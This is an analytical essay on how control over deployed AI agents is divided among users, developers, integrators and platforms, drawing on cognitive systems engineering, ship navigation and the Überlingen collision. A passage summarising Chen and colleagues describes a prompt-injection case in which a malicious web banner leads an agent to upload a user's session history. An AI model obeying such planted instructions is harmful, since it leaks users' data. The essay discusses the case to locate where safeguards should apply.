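# Where control over an AI agent lies: users, model developers, integrators and platforms

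## Control, joint cognitive systems and the four parties to a deployed assistant

An AI agent, or AI assistant, is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to carry out a task. Agents file paperwork, answer email, write and run code, and shop on websites. Four parties share control of an agent. The *user*, a person or an organisation, gives it a task. The *model developer* trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The *integrator* builds a product around the model, with instructions, permissions and an interface. The agent acts on *platforms*, outside services such as a shop or a cloud host, whose operators have their own rules.

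When an agent does something nobody wanted, it is often hard to tell which of these parties could have prevented it. Researchers studying control rooms and cockpits faced a similar problem decades ago, and two of their approaches are useful here. Research on joint cognitive systems treats people and machines as one unit that keeps a process under control, while research on distributed cognition treats thinking as spread across people, tools and records.

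### A travel claim, step by step

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who returns from a business trip and asks Claude, running in Anthropic's product Claude Cowork, to submit the receipts. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense, and submit it through the employer's expense system. When Claude carries out the plan, the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap or other rules that might apply, so it stops and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The employee agrees, and Claude updates its plan based on the policy and continues.

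Several parties shaped those few minutes. The employee chose the task, supplied the photos, and had decided beforehand which tools to switch on and which actions needed approval. The request reached the model through the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. In Anthropic's example, the harness might contain a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Whoever built the product would have written that rule. The model's tendency to pause for the employee's input on the cap came from training, in which Anthropic constructs ambiguous scenarios and reinforces the choice to pause. When the model was ready to submit, the harness passed its tool call to the expense system. The system's reply depended on the cap the employer had set and on how much the software vendor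 had chosen to report about a breach. That reply went back through the harness to the model, which then put a question to the employee.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained system. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails. The tools are the services and applications the model can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. Without them, the agent can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent therefore has access to different data, with different stakes, on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

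These parts do not match the four parties one to one. No single party controls the environment. The integrator decides what the product can reach, the employer decides what the laptop can reach, and the employee decides whether to let the assistant into the shared drive. One company can also be more than one party. Anthropic is both model developer and integrator in the travel claim, and it would be the platform too if it also sold the expense software. A user is also the integrator when they self-host an agent, which means running it on their own machine and connecting it to message channels, long-lived memory and tools of their choosing, and set its permissions.

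Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed research on agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones, and concluded that ownership of control is spread over four stages of an agent's life cycle. During creation, developers shape what the model has learned to expect and prefer. During deployment, the teams that put the agent into service connect it to tools, permissions and accounts. During operation, operators and end users decide what to approve and when to step in. During maintenance, the people who look after registries, plugins and identity systems determine whether earlier safeguards still hold. The first three groups correspond well to the model developer, integrator and user. The fourth corresponds less well to the platform, since a plugin registry is not quite the same as a website on which an agent acts.

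Chen and colleagues' more useful point is that a failure can appear at one stage and begin at an earlier one. In their example, a user sends an agent to a customer portal to download one invoice. A malicious banner on the page carries an instruction to export the full session history "for troubleshooting". The agent has broad permission to upload files to the cloud and needs no approval to do so. The failure becomes visible during operation, when the agent uploads the files. But Chen and colleagues assign a problem to the earliest stage at which someone introduced it or could still have constrained it, which here is deployment, when someone granted the broad permission.

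Chen and colleagues call their analytical scheme a heuristic, not a causal model, and they did not measure how often failures begin in each stage. Anthropic takes a similar view, writing that security depends on "choices made by every party involved", though as a company that sells agents it has an obvious interest in spreading the responsibility. Chen and colleagues, who come from a Beijing university, a telecoms operator and a state-linked research academy, have less reason to favour that view.

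### What Hollnagel and Woods mean by control

Whether control is spread over several parties depends on what control means. The most developed account comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed around nuclear plants and other industrial control rooms. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), traces the field to problems that became clear in the 1970s: computers were making work more complex, companies were introducing them clumsily, and the models of the time treated the human operator as a fairly simple processor of information. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of the result. The field's founders, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, set out their theory in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005).

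They describe control as the ability to direct how events unfold and to correct them when they go wrong. Control does not require a product, so a tightrope walker is in control for as long as she keeps her balance. A *cognitive system* is any system that can change its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", a phrase quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of the book. This means that the system keeps things orderly when they would otherwise drift into disorder. Linköping University's cognitive systems laboratory says more plainly that such a system "is able to control what it does". People, organisations and certain machines all qualify.

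A *joint cognitive system* is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. A person with a tool is one example. Baxter adds that the field concentrates on cases with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events move at a pace the user does not set. An AI assistant has the first two, and it has the third whenever it keeps working while its user does something else. Because the definition is about performance, researchers can study a language model and its user as a joint system without first settling whether the model really thinks.

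The theory centres on a feedback loop, the contextual control model. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), describe it for an airliner. The crew act on their understanding of the situation. Their action, together with outside events and disturbances, changes what the aircraft does. Feedback then alters the crew's understanding, which leads to their next action. An AI agent's working cycle looks much the same, since Anthropic describes it as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. But Hollnagel and Woods include both the people and the automation in the loop. On their view, control would be poor if the software's cycle ran smoothly while the person had lost track of what was going on.

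The quality of control depends on the circumstances, above all on time. Hollnagel and Woods distinguish four modes of control, which Woltjer and colleagues summarise as follows.

| Mode | Goals in play | Time, as the people involved perceive it | Basis for choosing the next action | Checking of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Random | Rudimentary |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Habit or association | Concrete |
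| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Plans or experience | Detailed |
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Models and predictions | Elaborate |

Under strategic control, an employee with a free afternoon could read the expense policy, work out which charges will be rejected, and deal with them before filing anything. Under tactical control, the employee follows the usual procedure. When the month-end deadline is close, the same employee takes up whichever claim the system has just flagged, and with a minute left may click on whatever makes the warning disappear. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) also describes the model as emphasizing time, with people using the strategic mode only when they have a great deal of it and falling into the scrambled mode when they have almost none.

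An AI assistant and its user do not have the same amount of time to act. The software may have all the time it needs to fill in forty forms while its user is still reading the first, so the agent follows a plan and the user can only react. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) divides the tactical mode into attended and unattended kinds. Someone who starts an assistant on a familiar task and turns to other work is a fair example of the unattended kind, because a plan still guides the work but nobody is watching closely enough to notice when it no longer fits the situation.

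Some evidence supports the modes. Woltjer and colleagues put twelve airline crews in a simulated Boeing 747-400 and gave them a shifting wind on the approach, a subtle autopilot fault, and then a bird strike that knocked out one engine and damaged two others. They scored nine of the crews' responses to the engine trouble against seven actions that industry experts expected. One crew made time for itself, evaluated, acted, evaluated again and recapped. The researchers classed its control as between tactical and strategic, and it scored 71%. Another crew discussed the engines at length without deciding anything. It was classed between scrambled and opportunistic, and scored 29%. However, the modes and scores match only loosely. A crew that acted fast with little discussion, and so counted as opportunistic, scored 57%, the same as a crew in the tactical mode. The researchers assigned the modes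 by judgement, and the score gives every expected action equal weight. The modes therefore seem more reliable for describing how crews lose control than for measuring how much control they still have.

### Four layers, and who holds them

A single control loop poorly describes how pilots choose where to land while keeping the wings level, so Hollnagel and Woods extended their model to four loops that run in parallel. The lowest, *tracking*, is the direct handling of the process, such as adjusting the speed or moving the flaps. Above it, *regulating* carries out the pieces of a plan, for instance by deciding to reduce speed ahead and setting the values for it. *Monitoring* covers making the plan and checking that it still holds, as when a crew follows its flight path and reworks it around weather. *Targeting*, the highest, sets and resets the goals, and includes the decision to divert to another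 airport. Goals pass down as targets for the layers below, and feedback passes up. Hollnagel and Woods considered it crucial to have several layers, but not to have exactly four, and Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five before settling on four.

The travel claim has the same layers, but they belong to different parties.

Tracking is reading a figure off a photo and entering it in a field. The model does this with tool calls that the harness runs, and the expense system determines what the field will accept. Regulating is deciding which receipt comes next, which category it goes in and whether it crosses the hundred-dollar threshold. The model makes these decisions using the integrator's rules and the platform's categories. The model and the employee share the monitoring. The model drafts the plan and compares it with events, and the employee can amend it. How readily the model refers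 a doubtful point back to the employee depends on the developer's training.

Targeting concerns the overall purpose, which here is to get the money back within the rules. It lies with the employee and, behind the employee, the employer. If the hotel bill is over the cap, only they can decide whether to absorb the difference or ask for an exception. This agrees with Hollnagel and Woods's remark, reported by Bade, that a joint system's purpose is in practice often that of its human part, although organisations may have purposes of their own.

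The hotel charge begins at the lowest layer, as a form that the expense system flags. It becomes a monitoring problem when the model finds that its plan lacks a figure for the cap, and it may end up as a choice about goals. In the flight simulator, Woltjer and colleagues found that crews did better when the layers interacted often and regularly. Weaker crews made plans they never carried out, or noticed things at the controls and did not work them into the plan. Two pilots sitting side by side can link the layers with a few words. In the travel claim, almost every step upwards passes from one company's software to another's. The expense system has to report the reason for the flag, the harness has to pass the message on, the model has to treat it as a reason to ask rather than an obstacle to get around, and the employee has to be there to answer.

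### Where the joint system ends

An airliner also has outside parties: air traffic control, the airline and the manufacturer. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, reproduces a drawing by Hollnagel that shows the possible boundaries around an airliner nested inside one another. Which boundary to use depends on what one wants to analyse. Baxter similarly ties the boundary to the joint system's purpose and the focus of the study, and asks analysts to make it explicit.

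As a practical test, Hollnagel and Woods include something in the joint system if it matters for keeping control and the system can control it. Something that matters but lies beyond the system's control, as the weather does for a pilot, is part of the environment, and the system has to cope with it.

As a first guess, the joint system consists of the employee and the running assistant, and its purpose is to file a correct claim. The employee matters to that purpose, and the assistant can draw on them by asking questions while they are at their desk. An employee who has gone home is in practice outside the system until morning. The harness is partly inside. The user can change its permission settings, so those are inside, but the integrator's instructions, which matter just as much, are outside unless the integrator has opened them to editing. The model is also partly inside, because the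 employee can direct what it does in this run but cannot control the training that determines how it interprets instructions. The expense system is essential to the task but almost entirely outside, because the employee can submit claims to it and appeal to the finance department but cannot change the cap.

So the smallest natural joint system, a person and an assistant, leaves out much of what determines whether it stays in control. Widening the boundary to include Anthropic brings in the model's training and the fixed instructions, since Anthropic can change both. But it changes them between runs, in a new version of the model or the product. Two kinds of control therefore need separate names. *Control set in advance* is steering the agent through the training, permissions, default settings and terms of service that the parties fix before a run. *Control during the run* is steering the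 agent by watching, approving, redirecting or stopping it while it works. Widening the boundary adds far more control set in advance and may add no control during the run.

Recent work on people and AI often considers only the person and the AI they work with. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) describes a collaboration in which humans and AI systems pursue shared goals and humans keep the final decision-making authority. Xu also addresses the people who design and deploy AI, and wants them to put human needs first. But the collaboration itself has only two sides, the human and the AI, and Xu doesn't specify whether the human with final authority is the employee, the finance department, or the engineer who chose the hundred-dollar threshold. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) is deliberately narrower and studies how one person's thinking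 is organised while AI takes part in it. That focus is sensible for studying how AI affects a person's habits of thought. When the question is who steers an assistant, though, it makes a product team's decision look like something "the AI" did.

### Doing the work and governing it

Ru's framework draws a distinction needed for the wider question, between carrying out a step and governing the activity. The party that governs sets the goal and the criteria, decides what comes next and when to stop, and makes the final judgement. A person can hand over the searching, drafting and arithmetic and still govern all of it. A person can also do all the typing and arithmetic without governing, if they have accepted from an AI system what the problem is and what would count as a good answer. If two people each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to supply the central argument, a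 count of uses would not show the difference. Ru presents this as a framework with propositions still to be tested, and the support for it so far is conceptual.

The agent does nearly all the work in the travel claim, but it shares the governing with the employee, the integrator and the expense system, none of which needs to handle the receipts. The employee decides that the claim should be submitted. The integrator supplies one of the criteria, the threshold above which an expense deserves a second look. The expense system provides a list of categories, and a dinner that fits none of them will go under the nearest one.

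In a passage that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods warn that when designers give people a small set of menu items or icons, they make anticipated situations easy and everything else difficult, so that the "user-friendly interface becomes a strait-jacket" and serves the designer's purpose over the operator's. Anthropic lists three permission settings for an action: always allow, needs approval, and block. An employee who uses these settings controls the assistant within a range that someone else set. None of the three would let the employee have the assistant file hotel bills below the cap on its own and ask about the rest.

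Responsibility is separate from both. It concerns who ought to answer for the result, whereas control concerns what a party was able to do. The employee who signs the claim answers to the employer for every figure on it, including any that the model misread and the employee never looked at. The engineer who chose the threshold also steered the claim but will probably never hear of it. Legal duties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, may fall on parties with much control or very little. Arguments about blame tend to assume who could have done what, so it helps to establish that first.

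Distributed cognition is a way to find out who knew what. Its central claim, according to Harris, is that knowledge and thinking are spread across people, tools and objects, so a researcher should follow how information is represented and passed along. In long division on paper, for example, the paper holds the intermediate steps and the person has to remember only the procedure. In a cockpit, the weather radar displays a storm, and the first officer sees it and starts to work out a new route. The captain, who has not looked at the radar, sees the first officer busy with the charts and realises, without anyone speaking, that the flight will have to divert. Edwin Hutchins, whose studies of ships and cockpits founded the approach, looked for thinking in exchanges like this. In the travel claim, the nightly cap exists as a rule in the expense system and as a sentence in a document on the shared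 drive. It is not in the model, and the employee may not remember it, so the run can succeed only if someone or something passes it on.

### Four questions for each party

With these distinctions in hand, one can examine any deployed agent by putting four questions to each party in turn:

1. Who set the goal?
2. Who could see what was happening?
3. Who could change or stop it?
4. Who could do so in time?

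The first question concerns governing and corresponds to the targeting layer. The other three follow the feedback loop, which fails if information about events does not arrive, if the party that receives it cannot act, or if its actions take effect too late. These questions, and the idea of a control gap introduced below, are working tools for the cases that follow and are not established parts of the theory.

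These questions are easy to answer for the hotel charge. The employee set the goal, learned of the flag because the assistant reported it, and could stop the claim before it was submitted. The expense system's operator could refuse the claim in time, but saw only what the agent had typed, not the photo. Anthropic had steered the agent beforehand, through training and the harness. It also monitors live traffic, but to block attacks rather than to check one person's hotel bill.

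The second question needs particular care because viewing a task through an assistant differs from viewing it directly. Hollnagel and Woods distinguish tools that extend a person's reach, as an amplifier does, from tools that stand between the person and the process, as an interpreter does. According to Bade's report of their account, the operator's understanding may come to depend on the surface presentation when the tool is of the second kind. For example, someone who files expenses by hand sees the form, the category list and the error message, while someone who uses an assistant sees what it writes about those things.

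Harris cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who held that the question for successful automation should be "how do we get along together", rather than who has control. On this view, automation is a good team player when others can observe what it does and direct it easily, and it causes trouble when it is strong and silent. This is surely the better starting point for two pilots and an autopilot. It transfers less well to parties who never meet, such as an employee, a product team and a software vendor, who all have contracts but can't see the whole system. The second and third questions are also about whether the automation is observable and easy to direct, the qualities Dekker values in a teammate.

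The *seams*, the points where one party's part of the system ends and another's begins, deserve the closest attention. Lundberg and Johansson, whose Joint Control Framework deals with episodes in which control may shift between people and machines, similarly write of a system's "joints". A seam here lies between parties, so it can run between two pieces of software that no person touches. Seams are unavoidable, and most cause no serious trouble. The hotel charge crossed the seam between the expense system and the assistant with only a short delay.

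A *control gap* is a point where an outcome needed steering but no single party had the information, the means and the time to steer it. Suppose one receipt is blurred and the model reads a hotel bill of 130 dollars as 180. The harness in this version requires no confirmation, the figure is below the cap, and the expense system accepts it, so the wrong amount goes through even though every party's part worked as intended. The employee could have corrected the amount, but saw only a message that the claim had been submitted. The vendor's software could have held the claim back, but had nothing to compare the figure with. The integrator could have required confirmation for every submission, but had decided against it months earlier. The developer could, and perhaps will, train the next version of the model to read blurred receipts better or ask about them.

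## A ship's navigation team and a mid-air collision: control spread over people and instruments

The wrong amount on the blurred receipt went through because the people who could have corrected it did not see it in time. Crews of ships and airliners have faced the same problem for much longer. Detailed records describe how they usually cope, and how they failed to one night when two aircraft collided in mid-air.

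### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) traces his study of navigation to a day in November 1980 that he spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship bound for Seattle, which he had boarded to study the people who ran its steam plant. At sea, one person usually navigates alone. Near a port, the ship has less room to manoeuvre and, Hutchins writes, the calculations may be more than one person can manage, so a team takes over. Its main job is to establish the ship's position on the chart, usually every three minutes. A ship at ten knots covers about a thousand yards in that time.

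The cycle begins with two sailors, one on each side of the ship, who look through telescopic sights connected to the gyrocompass. On a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. A sailor sighting a water tower, for example, reads 157 off a scale and reports it over the intercom. This is the tower's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. On the bridge, a recorder writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets a protractor-like tool to 157 and draws a line on the chart through the tower's printed symbol. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Two more bearings give two more lines, and the ship is in the small triangle where the three cross. Another sailor measures the water's depth to check the position against the depths on the chart. From the course and speed, the plotter then projects where the ship will be when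 the team repeats the cycle. The conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement, uses the plot to decide when to turn.

The direction of the tower has now been expressed as the angle of a telescope, a spoken number, a written number and a pencil line. Each change makes the next step possible, because a written number lasts longer than a spoken one and a pencil line can cross other lines. Each change also loses some information. The pencil line, for example, does not show whether the sailor had a clear view.

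No one in this cycle navigates the ship alone. The sailor who sights the tower does not know the ship's position, and the plotter who knows it may not have looked at the tower. Hutchins concludes that the team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

A ship's navigation team makes fewer mistakes than the people in it. *Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, reports surprisingly high rates of error in navigation teams on several ships, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all the errors themselves. Two lines of bearing are enough to fix a position, but the team plots a third because a mistake in any of them enlarges the triangle they form. The sailor who takes a bearing may treat it as just three digits and miss an absurd one, but the plotter has to turn it back into a direction and often sees that it can't be right. Sailors also begin with the simplest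 jobs and move up along the path the data takes, so a plotter who sees a bad line has usually taken bearings before and can guess what went wrong.

According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person needs three things to catch an error: access to the error or some sign of it, knowledge of what should have happened, and attention to spare. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches. The drawback is that the evaluator could otherwise share the work and perhaps prevent some errors.

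### When the gyrocompass failed

On one ship entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. Without it, the sights could give only relative bearings, the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a line for the chart, the team had to work out:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The heading now came from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. For a landmark 100 degrees to the right of the bow, a compass reading of 50 degrees and corrections of 2 and 14 degrees give a true bearing of 166 degrees, the sum of the four.

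For three landmarks this takes nine additions, and the next round is only minutes away. The last three terms add up to the ship's true heading, which is the same for all three landmarks if the sailors take the bearings at the same time. Working it out once reduces the nine additions to five. One person can also prepare the heading while another adds the relative bearings as they come in, so the team's method of calculation and its division of work depend on each other.

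Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically through ways of calculating and of organising themselves before settling into a stable arrangement. Nobody had designed this arrangement, though in retrospect it looks like the work of a good designer. Some parts of the response came from conscious thought, but the division of labour came mostly from individuals adjusting to what their own task seemed to require at the time. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

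That is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident, though it was closely observed. A plainer reading is that each person adapted to their neighbours until the pattern held. Even this shows that a team can find a working arrangement without anyone in charge of it, though its members probably need to hear one another and know one another's jobs. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, Hutchins later returned to his video recordings with the hypothesis that the team's resilience came partly from how navigators use their bodies in the work. If so, some of that resilience may be hard to reproduce between pieces of software.

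### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner slowing down to land has to extend the flaps and slats on its wings, and the right speed for each stage depends on its weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of these speeds. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument, opens a booklet of speed cards to the page for that weight, and props it where both pilots can see it. This pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to those values around the rims of their airspeed dials. At 122,000 pounds, the bugs go to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Later, when the crew are much busier, they only have to see which bug the needle is approaching.

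Speed bugs turn a task of remembering and comparing numbers into one of judging whether two marks are close together. People usually call them memory aids, but Hutchins disagrees because the pilots' own memories are no better than before. In his account, the cockpit as a whole remembers. The card also preserves an earlier decision about the aircraft's weight. That weight is printed on the card, a few inches below the instrument that displays the current weight, so either pilot can check whether the decision still holds.

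A permission setting in an AI assistant similarly lets the user decide something at a quiet moment and rely on it at a busy one. But a bare "always allow" has no equivalent of the weight on the card, so six months later the user can't tell from the setting what circumstances it was meant for.

*How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* combines distributed cognition with joint cognitive systems. It credits Hutchins's paper and a later one with improving on the study of pilots one at a time, but finds that both fall short of describing the cockpit as a joint cognitive system, and it works towards what it calls a kinetic description. Designing an assistant seems to require both approaches. A log may contain complete information about the steps an assistant took and still be useless for control if the user reads it the next day.

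### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Two aircraft collided at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. Germany had delegated control of this part of its airspace to the Swiss control centre in Zurich.

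Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was handling the two airliners from one desk and a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen from the next desk, on a different radio frequency. Technicians reorganising the centre's systems that night had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a fallback mode. The controller did not realise that this mode gave no visual warning of conflicts. The backup telephone system then developed a fault, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen without success.

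Both airliners carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. It first alerts a crew to nearby traffic and, if the danger persists, issues a resolution advisory. The advisories are complementary, so when one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend". *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins by laying out the events from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. The BFU's times fit the same arrangement.

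| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | Crew discuss an aircraft on their TCAS display | Crew apparently unaware | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a conflict warning and cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:33:49 | Level flight | Level flight | Last moment for Zurich to order a normal descent |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert, with the copilot out of his seat | Zurich has not yet acted |
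| 21:34:49 | Captain calls for a descent | Order audible on the shared frequency | Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Begins to descend as TCAS gives "climb" | TCAS gives "descend", and the captain complies | Aircraft are now closer than the required seven nautical miles |
| 21:35:03 | Acknowledges a second order to descend | Descending | Zurich repeats the order, then turns to the Airbus |
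| 21:35:19 | Descending | Reports a "TCAS descent" | Zurich misses the report as the Airbus calls |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS gives "increase climb", but the descent goes on | Descending | Zurich believes the conflict is over |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order to descend seemed to confirm the decision, and the crew kept descending despite another reminder from the copilot.

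The written rules did not settle whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The guide from the crew's training called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, but warned against hesitating to follow it. BFU found the rules at every level, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) down to the airlines, "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* likewise reported that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules differently.

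Either safeguard would have worked alone. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's order came late, but it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend. The controller could not see the advisories, so a pilot had to report them by radio. The Boeing's captain was flying alone while his copilot returned to his seat, and then found the frequency busy. The crew took 23 seconds to report, and the controller never took the message in. BFU doubted that he could have found a reliable remedy in the time left even if he had known that both aircraft were descending.

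BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller tells them, and that ICAO start work on sending advisories to the ground automatically. ICAO has since accepted that TCAS takes precedence, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a website for pilots.

### Two controllers, one aircraft

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, uses this collision in *Engineering a Safer World* to show what can happen when several controllers act on the same process. In her account, a controller can be a person or a machine, but it must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of how the process works and what state it is in, and be able to observe that state. The need for a model adds to the four questions in the previous section, because a person can see what is happening and still misunderstand it.

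The Zurich controller had the right goal and a working radio. He could observe the aircraft, though his radar picture refreshed only every twelve seconds. His model was wrong because he took the Tupolev's descent to mean the danger was over. The Tupolev's captain could see the other aircraft on a display and had heard both commands, but his model apparently didn't include the fact that an order to climb in his cockpit almost certainly meant an order to descend in the other one.

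In Leveson's scheme, control can fail because a necessary action is missing, mistimed or stopped too soon, because an action is unsafe, or because a correct command is not carried out. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller gave the order at least a minute too late to maintain normal separation, and the Tupolev's crew did not follow a correct TCAS advisory.

Following the French researcher Leplat, she expects problems in two kinds of area. In an *overlap area*, such as the Tupolev's altitude, two controllers influence the same thing, and their decisions may conflict. In a *boundary area*, neighbouring controllers look after adjoining processes, and each may leave a task to the other. In Leplat's example, a signal between a steelworks' blast furnace and its transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. He also cites a study of the steel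 industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where groups worked on something together, although such work was a small part of the total.

The Zurich centre also had boundary problems. Its manual required someone to warn neighbouring centres before the telephones were switched off, but did not assign the task to anyone. The departing supervisor thought the system manager was responsible for explaining the technical work, and neither of the two system managers made sure the controller understood what he would lose during it.

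As a result, there was a control gap a little over two minutes before the collision. The controller in Karlsruhe had the information and enough time to act on it, but no working telephone line. The controller in Zurich had a radio and enough time but had not noticed the conflict, although it was on his radar screen. In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, he had access but lacked attention. The last half-minute is harder to classify because the Tupolev's captain had both commands, the controls and some time to act. This was closer to an overlap than a gap, and there was no clear rule for resolving it.

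### Does control have a location?

One response to these cases is that asking where control resides is a mistake. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh draw the boundary of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, rather than by whether they are in the same place. A ship's position comes from the sights, the log, the chart and the people who use them, and if any of these is missing, the team may be unable to work out where the ship is. In a control loop, too, the goal, action, model and observation can each lie with a different party, and naming one party as the holder of control credits it with what only the whole loop can do.

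Leveson similarly argues that accidents have no "root cause" and result from a control structure that was inadequate to keep the process within safe limits. This view is useful in practice because an investigation that stopped at the controller in Zurich might have led to his replacement but left the night roster, the telephones and the rules on TCAS unchanged.

But talk of the whole system can hide who had power over whom. On Hutchins's ship, knowledge is spread across the team that computes the position, but the team doesn't share command. A sailor at a sight cannot order a turn, while the conning officer can. In Zurich, only management could end the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. At least one control-room assistant sensed that the controller was annoyed with the technicians, but the assistants generally kept out of operational matters because some controllers regarded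 comments from them as overstepping. A diagram that showed all these people as equal boxes joined by arrows would leave out these differences in authority. It would also suit any company that preferred not to answer for its part, as would saying that "the ecosystem" controls an AI assistant.

This objection is compatible with viewing the system as a whole. The three lines together fix a position, but a navigator can still work out how much each one matters. A one-degree error moves the line from a landmark 4,000 yards away by about 70 yards, and the line from a landmark 10,000 yards away by about 175. We can similarly compare the parties to a system by asking what each could have changed and when.

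BFU did roughly this, although German law bars it from assigning blame. It separated the immediate causes, which were the late order and the descent against the advisory, from systemic ones such as the staffing and the rules. It addressed its recommendations to whoever could act on them: ICAO on precedence, the Swiss regulator on staffing and telephones, the Russian authority on simulator training, and the American regulator on the wording of the TCAS manufacturer's manual. The Tupolev's captain could have changed the outcome in the last half-minute, but he could not have rewritten the manual. Management could have kept two controllers at their desks on any night in the preceding years. Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, it would have reversed the advisories and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the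 new command.

I think the reply succeeds, with one complication.

What one party could have changed depends on what the others were doing. The controller's late order would have been enough to prevent the collision if the aircraft had not had TCAS, and the BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not given that order. Parties can therefore be compared by how much they could change and when, but their shares of control will not add up to 100 percent.

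### One chain of command, or several firms

The most important difference between a navy ship and a deployed AI assistant is that the ship has a single chain of command and everyone aboard wants to avoid running aground. The plotter can ask for a doubtful bearing to be taken again, and the captain can settle a dispute. The parties to an assistant are separate firms and people with different interests. A shop may want the user to spend more, while the integrator may want fewer interruptions and the user a low price. Nobody can give orders to all of them, and any of them may have a reason to withhold information. Plotters have usually taken bearings themselves, but the parties to an assistant have not learned one another's jobs, and few people who file expenses with one have ever trained a model.

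The parties at Überlingen fell somewhere between a ship's team and an assistant's parties. They included a Swiss air navigation company, a Russian crew and a freighter registered in Bahrain, with no common employer. They all wanted the aircraft to stay apart, but coordination between them still failed. The ship is therefore probably too hopeful a model of how well an assistant's parties will correct one another's mistakes, and even a shared goal would not be enough to fix that.

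Aviation at least has an international body that can set one order of precedence for everyone. The two TCAS units were also designed to coordinate with each other, but the controller was outside that arrangement. An assistant that opens a shop's website for the first time is often in much the same position as the controller.

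## A coding assistant and its user: approvals, plans and interruptions

The Zurich controller could not see the commands that TCAS was giving the pilots. The user of an AI assistant can usually see more, through progress messages and requests for permission, and has a button to stop the work. Companies that sell agents often cite these features when explaining who is in control. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because the product asks before consequential actions and lets them interrupt it or take over the browser. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, quote this assurance and argue that it omits most of what users would need to be in control.

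Coding assistants are a good test of the assurance because programmers adopted agents early and Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its assistant, Claude Code. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic is both the model developer and the integrator.

### Five ways to steer a coding assistant

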